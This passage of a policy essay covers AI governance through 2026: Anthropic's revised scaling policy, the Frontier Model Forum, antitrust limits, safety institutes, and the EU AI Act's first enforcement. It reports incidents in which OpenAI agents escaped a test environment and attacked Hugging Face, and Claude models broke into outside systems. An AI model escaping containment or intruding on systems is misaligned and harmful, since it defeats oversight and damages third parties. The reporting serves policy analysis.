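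Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

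In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", and said that it might be impossible for any company to meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments.

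Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic would delay until it matched them. This second promise works a little like a treaty's minimum participation clause, except that Anthropic judges for itself whether its rivals qualify, whereas anyone can count how many states have ratified a treaty. Neither promise covers the case in which a careless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

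The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded every laboratory's safety pledges were worthless. Whether Anthropic also broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. They allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did at length. But the Seoul promise to halt makes no exception for what competitors do, so the new policy is hard to reconcile with it.

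The old pledge was easy to withdraw because only Anthropic's own board has to approve changes to the policy. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy.

### The Frontier Model Forum

If no developer wants to go first, developers could move together. They already have a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps its members share information. It does not lobby, according to its director's June 2026 testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

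The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is an information-sharing agreement from March 2025. Members can confidentially warn each other about new jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards), attempts to break into their systems, and dangerous abilities in their models. The Forum's *Progress Update* claims that members have used the agreement to make their models safer, but outsiders can't verify this because the exchanges are secret. Sharing is voluntary, and in early 2026 the Forum was still only planning to try including other developers.

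Forum members averaged 74% in the White House study, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's guides may have helped, but its members also have the most money and staff to spend on safety, and most had signed the commitments earlier, so they might well have scored higher without the Forum.

A trade body can rarely punish a member, because it depends on its members for money and any of them can leave. Its heaviest penalty is usually expulsion, which only works if membership is very valuable, as it is for a broker on a stock exchange. A developer that left the Forum would lose some useful warnings but could keep selling its models to everyone, and the remaining members would lose its information. They could try a heavier penalty, such as refusing to do business with it, but rivals who agree to cut off a competitor risk breaking competition law.

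### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the harms and benefits of others. An agreement among AI developers to slow down could count as a restriction of output or innovation, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Exemptions, such as one for joint research, give only partial protection.

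Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, supposedly because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a group of competitors cannot justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An AI company that says "we agreed to wait because racing is unsafe" would be making nearly the same argument.

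Sharing a jailbreak is legally much safer, because each company remains free to decide what to build and when to sell it. The legal risk of common tests is somewhere in between. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps write a test can influence whether a competitor's model passes. In December 2024, American regulators withdrew their guidelines on which kinds of cooperation they would not challenge. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance even on sharing security information.

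In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down together. Within days, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed antitrust class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies had already agreed to slow development, and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). They did not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

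The developers disagreed about antitrust law. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic had suggested a limited government waiver, while OpenAI said the companies could work together on safety without one. They may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Each company can invite outside inspectors without a waiver, but a joint timetable for releasing models is much riskier legally. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether such a timetable needed special protection.

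Competition law therefore gives developers both a real reason and a convenient excuse not to agree among themselves to delay. A statute that imposed the same delay on every developer would remove the reason and the excuse.

### Government testers who need permission

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit to test models for dangerous abilities. In November 2024 ten founding members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission, launched a network to coordinate this work. China was not among them. The network's mission statement describes its members as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), and most of them have no power to give companies orders.

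A developer that wants its model tested gives an institute access, often before release. The institute tries to make the model do something dangerous and tells the developer what it found. The developer normally decides which models to hand over, how early, and whether to switch off the safeguards so that testers can see how the model behaves without them. If the developer refuses access, an institute without legal powers can only complain or test the public version.

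Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the White House study's standard for sharing information with the government, because each had signed an agreement that gave the American institute access to its models. By June 2026 many developers had voluntary arrangements with the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Meserole. aicentral reports that the center has completed more than 40 evaluations. This is quite a lot of access for a body with no power to demand it. In return, developers get free expert testing and the goodwill of governments that might otherwise legislate. But an institute that depends on developers' consent has a reason to avoid upsetting them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes sharing with governments as potentially informal and "shaped by mutual agreement", so a company could stop sharing when it had most to hide.

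Unlike most of the network's other members, the European Commission can legally demand information and access, under the AI Act. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has since worked on common methods for evaluating models, which could become useful to a regulator with legal powers, though the network itself has none.

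### Paris and New Delhi

The summit in Paris in February 2025 turned from safety towards investment and wider access to AI. About 60 countries signed its declaration, including China and India, but the United States and Britain declined. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill a promising industry, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not say enough about national security.

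A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, as did China. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) counts 88 countries and international organizations that endorsed it, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a later figure of more than 90. The declaration calls for transparency, wider access to AI, and more use of it in health care and education. A draft published by the Council of the European Union refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

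American policy had not softened. TIME reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He could still endorse the declaration because it required nothing of his government or any American company. Barrett explained widespread support for undemanding treaties in much the same way.

Companies made two new promises in New Delhi, to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test their models in more languages and cultures. Both are useful, but neither dealt with the severe risks at the centre of the Seoul commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that people had discussed loss of control and national security with great urgency in the summit's corridors, and that none of it reached the official outcome. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the fact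 that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

### The case for pledges

Defenders can argue that pledges take less time than laws. The White House announced its first company commitments eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but its duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Companies in different countries can also make the same pledge without any parliament having to act, as those on the Seoul list did.

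Pledges also let companies and governments learn before they write rules into law. Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds is good evidence for this. If Congress had put those thresholds into a statute in 2023, courts might now be arguing over tests that cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. But Anthropic also learned that a promise to stop could be expensive, and because the promise was voluntary, it was free to weaken it.

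The best defence of the pledges is that they serve as drafts for law. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped to inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. It has an interest in saying so, but GovAI agrees that company frameworks served as a foundation for those rules. But legislators most directly adopted the duty to write and publish a framework, the part of the Seoul commitments that companies had found easiest to keep.

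Pledges are harder to defend as a substitute for law. Companies scored 53% on average even though they had chosen their own commitments and knew the public was watching. The survey of bribery in Vietnam also gives little reason to expect AI developers to keep unenforced promises once doing so becomes expensive.

Still, companies sometimes pause development without being legally required to. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. But it paused only after the attack, and it could decide for itself when to resume.

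## 2021–2026: the European Union's AI Act and its first use against developers

OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack was voluntary, but because the company sells its models in the European Union, the AI Act requires it to assess the risks of its most powerful models and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to investigate and fine companies that fail to do so. The EU has about 450 million people, compared with four million in the invented Norland, so the Act is a real test of whether market states can bind firms based elsewhere. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* points out that most of the companies covered are not European.

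### How the law reaches a developer in California

Suppose Corvid, an invented company in California, trains a large language model and wants European customers. The Act applies once Corvid places the model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Corvid could do this by offering the model as a download, through a cloud service, through an online interface for programmers or inside an app. Using the model only within Corvid would also count if that use is essential to a service Corvid provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Act applies even if Corvid has no European office, though Corvid must appoint a representative in the EU. The 1987 bank-capital standard affected foreign banks in a similar way.

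Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises these companies), adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. *Article 51*, as published by the Commission, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) has such capabilities.

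A common rule of thumb estimates this figure by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. If Corvid's model has 200 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion fragments, the sum is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25,

so the model is just over the threshold. In the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), officials put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

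Corvid has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests. The Commission can reject the argument, and it can also designate a smaller model that seems dangerous enough. Corvid then has four further duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the clause:

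- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it, and document the results;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that come from the model's development;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against attackers.

The Act exempts developers that release their model's weights free of charge from some of its ordinary documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

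If the AI Office suspects that Corvid has neglected a duty, it can demand documents, interview employees and evaluate the model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can then request that Corvid reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps a fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Corvid had a turnover of €20 billion, the most it could pay is

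0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €100 million in revenue could in theory be fined 15% of it, although the fine must be proportionate. If Corvid's sales double to €40 billion in the year of the decision, its maximum fine is still €600 million, or 1.5% of that year's sales, because the limit is based on the previous year's turnover. The Commission must send Corvid its preliminary findings and hear its defence before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

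The €600 million fine is about eleven days of Corvid's sales. If a fifth of its revenue comes from the EU, leaving that market would cost Corvid €4 billion a year, so it would rather pay the fine than leave. For the same reason, the power to restrict or withdraw a model is probably the Commission's most serious threat, but a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

### The fight over foundation models

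General-purpose models were almost left out of these duties. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt mostly with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary published with the law, notes that the draft did not include general-purpose models. After ChatGPT became popular, the directly elected European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models. It adopted that version in June 2023, but the Act also needed the agreement of national governments.

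In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy refused to accept binding duties on foundation models, and Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting in protest. The three governments instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish standard information about their models and follow a code of conduct, with no sanctions at first. This would have made the central part of the Act very similar to the White House commitments of that summer.

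France wanted to protect Mistral, which three researchers had founded in Paris that spring. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was helping the company lobby. Germany had Aleph Alpha, another young company that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that a model is a general tool, like a programming language, and that the law should regulate the products people make with it. The argument has some merit, because the same model could summarize football reports and advise on chemical synthesis, and the dangers lie in what people do with it.

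Parliament's supporters replied that the companies building those products could not fix the underlying model. A hospital supplier that buys access to a model, for example, cannot retrain it or test it for dangers unrelated to hospitals. Some of the industry agreed. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade body for smaller technology companies, wanted duties on the model's developer because otherwise its members would have to answer for someone else's work. Campaign groups and prominent AI researchers also wrote open letters against exempting the developers.

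The negotiators settled in December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament got enforceable duties on the developer. The three governments got a threshold for the heavier duties so high that probably only one or two models then exceeded it, and a Code of Practice that developers could use to show compliance. France kept asking for changes until February 2024, when the EU's member governments approved the text unanimously. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and an investment from it. Some members of Parliament were angry because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's independent alternative to the large American companies.

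In this dispute France and Germany acted more like host states than market states. Each worried that a rule for everyone would hold back its own developer, the same worry that makes Washington reluctant. Most other member states had no such company, and Parliament could outlast the three governments because they still wanted the rest of the Act.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice, and who signed it

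The four duties leave a lot undecided, such as how many tests are enough and what counts as a serious incident. The Code of Practice fills in much of this. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it from September 2024, and almost 1,000 organizations and individuals could comment. Campaigners complained that the developers had their own workshops with the drafters and that the third draft moved some risks to fundamental rights onto an optional list. Companies complained that parts of the Code, especially those on outside testing, went beyond the Act. The Code was due by May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. The Commission adopted guidelines on the meaning of the Act's main terms eight days later, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

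The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a signatory writes a safety framework, normally has outsiders test each model, and sends the AI Office a report on the model at release. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". For example, a company has two days to give a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. As under the Seoul commitments, each developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it now has to justify the decision to a regulator that can disagree.

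*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that other parts, especially those on copyright, would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, objecting to legal uncertainty and to measures that it said went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list, published in August 2025.

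Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it is still bound by the law and has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, which could easily take more work. Signatories also got a gentler first year, in which the AI Office treated incomplete compliance as good faith, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. These modest rewards give a company a reason to join a voluntary code, and its legal duty remains if it leaves. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments offered no such rewards and had no legal duty that would remain after a company left.

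A week before the Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They argued that the rules were unclear and overlapping and, more convincingly, that companies could not prepare for standards that did not exist yet. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 as planned. Mistral signed the Code despite having asked for the delay.

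### American pressure and the Omnibus

The United States had opposed these rules since early 2025. That April the US mission in Brussels sent the Commission a letter criticizing the draft Code, according to press reports. In August President Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on American chip exports if their digital taxes or regulations discriminated against US technology companies. In December the US trade representative named European companies, including Mistral, that might face retaliatory fees or restrictions. The same month the State Department banned Thierry Breton, who had overseen the AI Act as a commissioner, from entering the United States. The ban concerned rules on online speech, not the AI Act, but officials working on AI could infer that they might face similar bans.

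The pressure looks much like what Washington did over the minimum tax, but the EU has given American developers no comparable exemption, so they have the same duties as everyone else. The Commission has also shown that it will fine a large US company under a different digital law. In July 2026 it announced a penalty of €890 million against Google for breaching the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest online platforms treat competitors. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price".

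In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring and policing. The Commission had proposed waiting until standards and other support were ready, with a limit of 16 months for the first group of systems, and the final law delays the rules for that group by the full 16 months. The Commission had also proposed giving companies already selling AI that generates text or images six extra months to make its output detectable as AI-generated. According to Soares, they got four months, until 2 December 2026.

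The Omnibus left the duties on the most powerful models largely unchanged. The Commission's texts of Articles 51 and 101, which mark amendments made up to 27 July 2026, show no change to the computing threshold or the fine. So the Omnibus mainly helped European banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use AI, along with their suppliers, and did little for OpenAI. This fits the complaints of European industry better than those of Washington, although American officials presumably welcomed any loosening of the rules. The two campaigns overlapped too much for anyone to separate their effects with confidence.

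### Four months of enforcement

The Act's duties had applied for a year when the Commission gained the power to punish breaches, days after two companies admitted that their own tests had gone badly wrong.

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, through a previously unknown software flaw. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. A configuration error had given those models internet access, and they got in through weak passwords or unprotected services.

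Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Commission officials said both companies had told them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both accounts may well be true, since Benifei does not work for the Commission. The duty to report incidents seems to have worked at least partly in this case, but less well later. In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said her officials had learned of some incidents from the press.

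The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler found misleading. The AI Office expected companies to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. It also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

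Virkkunen told the Act's scientific advisers on 9 October that the requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the first topic was security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The other topics were outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. The AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

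Accounts differ on when the Commission sent specific questions. Bloomberg says that it contacted OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent the companies specific questions the previous Friday, 6 November. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been, and how many in Europe. The companies had reported individual cases, but the Commission did not have an overall picture, and she suspected that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing either. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

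In December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act, and it has not fined any developer under these rules.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the nonprofit that had scored the companies' safety frameworks, predicted in July that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. So far, the Commission has been active but cautious. Its pace can seem slow next to OpenAI's agents, which needed a few days, but the Commission got answers from two foreign companies within a few weeks, something no signatory of a Seoul pledge could demand. Refusing to answer, or giving a misleading answer, can lead to a fine even if the underlying conduct turns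 out to be lawful.

Staffing is a more serious worry. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom only 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for another 38 employees, subject to the 2027 budget. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that they had already joined, which seems to be a mistake. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and the outside evaluators it uses had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A few dozen people cannot rerun every important test at every developer, so it would be reasonable to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, as Touzet suggests.

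### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

A market-access rule works by setting conditions on sale, but the press has generally described the summer's attacks as happening before anything had been sold. If the Act applies only once a model reaches customers, the Commission may have little authority over an accident in a laboratory.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* identifies two provisions that create the exemption. Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market" out of the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) excludes such work from the Act as a whole. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a Euronews report in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing.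 He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The attack affected some of Hugging Face's European customers. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

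The intuitive comparison to a virologist who lets a virus escape does not settle what "placing on the market" means, because the virologist has caused harm without selling anything. The Commission has better arguments in the text of the Act.

Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, which suggests that it covers at least some conduct before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may use the article by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The developers can answer that the duty applies only to providers of general-purpose models, and that the Act's definition of these models excludes unreleased ones. On this view, Article 55 covers how a company developed a model that it now sells. The duty and the definition are hard to reconcile, and a court could choose either reading.

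The duty to notify points more clearly towards the Commission's view. Corvid must notify the regulator once it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which could be months before release. So the legislators wanted the regulator to hear about some models during training, though telling a regulator that a model exists is a much smaller duty than containing it.

Hardwareluxx mentions a third route. The Act's exemption for research does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the attack on a working company took place in such conditions. But this limit is meant for tests that a company deliberately moves out of the laboratory to collect data, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test an agent on Hugging Face.

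The Commission's most promising argument may be the simpler one that the exemption protects work on a model only before its release. The Next Web identifies one of the two OpenAI models behind the attack as its flagship, Sol, which developers were already comparing with rivals on a public leaderboard. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it had all four duties for that model in July, including the duty to reduce risks, and it would matter less that this particular copy was in a test. Whether the model was already on sale in Europe is also a question for each Claude model in Anthropic's three cases. The duties for an unreleased model used alongside Sol would remain in dispute.

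The companies could also defend themselves on timing, because the attacks happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers. The duties themselves were already a year old by then, so the Commission could argue that it is punishing the breach of an existing rule. Its case would be stronger for anything that happened after that date, such as an incomplete reply or a failure to correct the testing methods. Only the Court of Justice can settle these questions, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court.

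The outcome will affect more than these two companies. Under the narrow reading, a developer could use a dangerous model inside its laboratory for a year and have no obligations under the Act until it released the model. Developers already use their best models to write code and run experiments, so much of the danger may come before release. Under the broad reading, officials in Brussels would supervise safety practices in San Francisco because an accident there could hurt Europeans. The US government would certainly object, since it called the minimum tax, a smaller intrusion, extraterritorial. But a country whose companies' servers have been attacked also has a fair complaint.

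### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU without a treaty. Companies adopt the European rule everywhere because running two versions of their business would cost more. Other governments also copy the rule into their own law, sometimes at the request of companies that already follow it. Bradford thinks the effect needs a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules. The rules also have to protect something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to treat Europe separately.

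The AI Act meets some of these conditions. The market is large, and Corvid can't escape the rule by moving its headquarters, because its European customers would still be in Europe. Regulatory capacity is more doubtful, given those 72 people. The outcome depends on whether a developer can separate its European business from the rest.

Training is hard to separate by region because large models are expensive and no company wants to train a second one just for Europe. If the AI Office makes Corvid fix a dangerous ability before release, customers in Brazil will probably get the repaired model too. Better security around the weights would probably also extend beyond Europe, because weights stolen in one country can be used anywhere.

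Developers can easily release a model in some regions and not others. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold from the EU its new models that handle images, blaming the unpredictability of European regulators. Its licence for those models then denied permission to companies and people based there. The dispute was mainly about privacy law, so it is limited evidence about the AI Act, but it showed that a developer can withhold a product from one continent at low cost. Reporting can also be confined to one region. A signatory of the Code sends its full safety report to the AI Office, and a government outside the EU, such as Indonesia's, has no right to see it.

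It is even harder to tell what the Act has changed in company practice. Much of the influence on safety frameworks ran from developers to the EU, since the Code drew on frameworks that companies already had. California now requires these frameworks too, so a developer that keeps one in 2027 may have two legal reasons to do so. The training data summary is a better candidate for a Brussels effect. Several leading developers had stopped disclosing details of their training data, and the Act requires them to publish a summary that anyone in the world can read.

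#### South Korea, Japan and China

The evidence that governments are copying the Act is also mixed. South Korea, Japan and China, which each have important AI companies or customers, have taken quite different approaches.

| Law | In force since | What it asks of AI companies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Safety measures for models trained with at least 10^26 operations; extra duties for "high-impact" uses; labels on generated content | Fines of up to 30 million won (under €20,000) |
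| Japan: AI Promotion Act | 2025 | Cooperation with government policy | None |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Security assessment and registration for many public services; control of content | Penalties under other laws; officials can suspend a service |

South Korea's law is the closest to the European model. Its "high-impact" uses resemble the EU's high-risk ones, and it also uses a computing threshold. It applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and large ones must appoint a local representative. Korean legislators had clearly studied the AI Act, but they made their own law much weaker. The threshold is ten times higher, the government promised at least a year without fines, and the maximum fine is less than Corvid, with its €20 billion turnover, would take in over thirty seconds.

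Japan took the opposite approach. Its law is meant to encourage AI, and the government relies on guidance and its power to investigate harmful cases. The law is barely binding, because no one can penalize a developer for ignoring it. Japanese officials knew the EU's approach well and concluded from the arguments over the Act that a lighter law would attract investment, so in this case the EU's example may even have discouraged imitation.

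China had binding rules for chatbots a year before the AI Act entered into force, and it wrote them for its own purposes. A company offering a generative service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service must also respect "core socialist values", a requirement with no European model. Chinese legislators do sometimes borrow from the EU, as they did for an earlier law on personal data. Like the AI Act, the chatbot rules have an exemption for models in development. They don't apply to a company that has not yet offered its model to the Chinese public, so an agent that escaped from a test in Hangzhou would raise much the same question as the one that escaped from OpenAI.

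## 2019–2026: treaties on AI, signed and proposed

A treaty could give developers the same duties in every country that joins, including the countries where they train their models. A market-access rule like the AI Act reaches only companies that want to sell in one territory. Governments have completed one treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which was still not in force in late 2026. Researchers and campaigners have proposed much stricter agreements, but no government has adopted any of them.

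### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization, separate from the EU, with 46 member states, including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine. It started studying the idea of an AI treaty in 2019 and negotiating one in 2022. According to the Council, its members drafted the text with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and six other non-member countries, including Australia and Israel. China took no part, so the treaty was unlikely to bind DeepSeek or Alibaba in China.

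The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had asked for a treaty that applied to everyone involved in AI, with ways to ensure compliance. The United States wanted a narrower one. According to Euractiv's reports from the talks, it persuaded the other governments in early 2023 to draft the treaty in closed sessions, which made it harder for campaigners to find out who had asked for what. It then argued, with support from allies including Britain and Canada, that the convention should cover governments' own use of AI and let each state decide about private companies. The European Commission resisted this. The United States had a practical reason for its position, since Congress had passed no general law on AI and a treaty with duties for companies might have required one.

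The compromise requires every member to apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a member can either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It must declare its choice and can change it later. The text does not define appropriate measures, so a government could plausibly cite laws it already has.

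The Dutch government's record of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), reproduces three declarations on how parties will apply it to companies. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to companies directly, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on the AI Act. Corvid, the hypothetical Californian developer, therefore gets no new duties from the EU's membership. The United States has not declared a choice.

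The convention's duties were not written with frontier developers in mind. People must be able to complain to an authority and to find out enough about an AI system to challenge a decision it helped to make. They must also know when they are dealing with a machine. Members must ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed repeatedly, and must be able to ban particular uses. These duties could help a person whose benefits an algorithm has wrongly stopped. But the convention sets no computing threshold, does not require testing whether a model could help with biological weapons, and imposes no fines.

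The convention has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The security exemption could cover a lot of frontier AI, because governments increasingly treat the most capable models as a security matter, as the United States did when it restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) predicts that the exemptions for national security and for most private-sector activity will limit what the convention achieves.

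Research and development are also exempt, except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which agents break into another company's systems might well be covered if they reach people's private data. The convention's wording is clearer on this point than the AI Act's, and the Commission and the developers disagree about how the Act applies to models in testing. But the EU has promised to carry out the convention through the AI Act, so the dispute would probably still be about the same articles of the Act.

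Members have to report to a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of their representatives, on what they have done. The Conference can make recommendations, but there is no court and no penalty. The OECD's working group on bribery has similarly modest powers, but its reviewers at least ask about particular cases.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. This minimum participation clause is undemanding because it does not require any frontier developer's home country to join.

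On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 20 states and the EU as signatories to the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The European Parliament had approved the ratification by 455 votes to 101, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the three-month wait would have kept the treaty from taking effect until February 2027.

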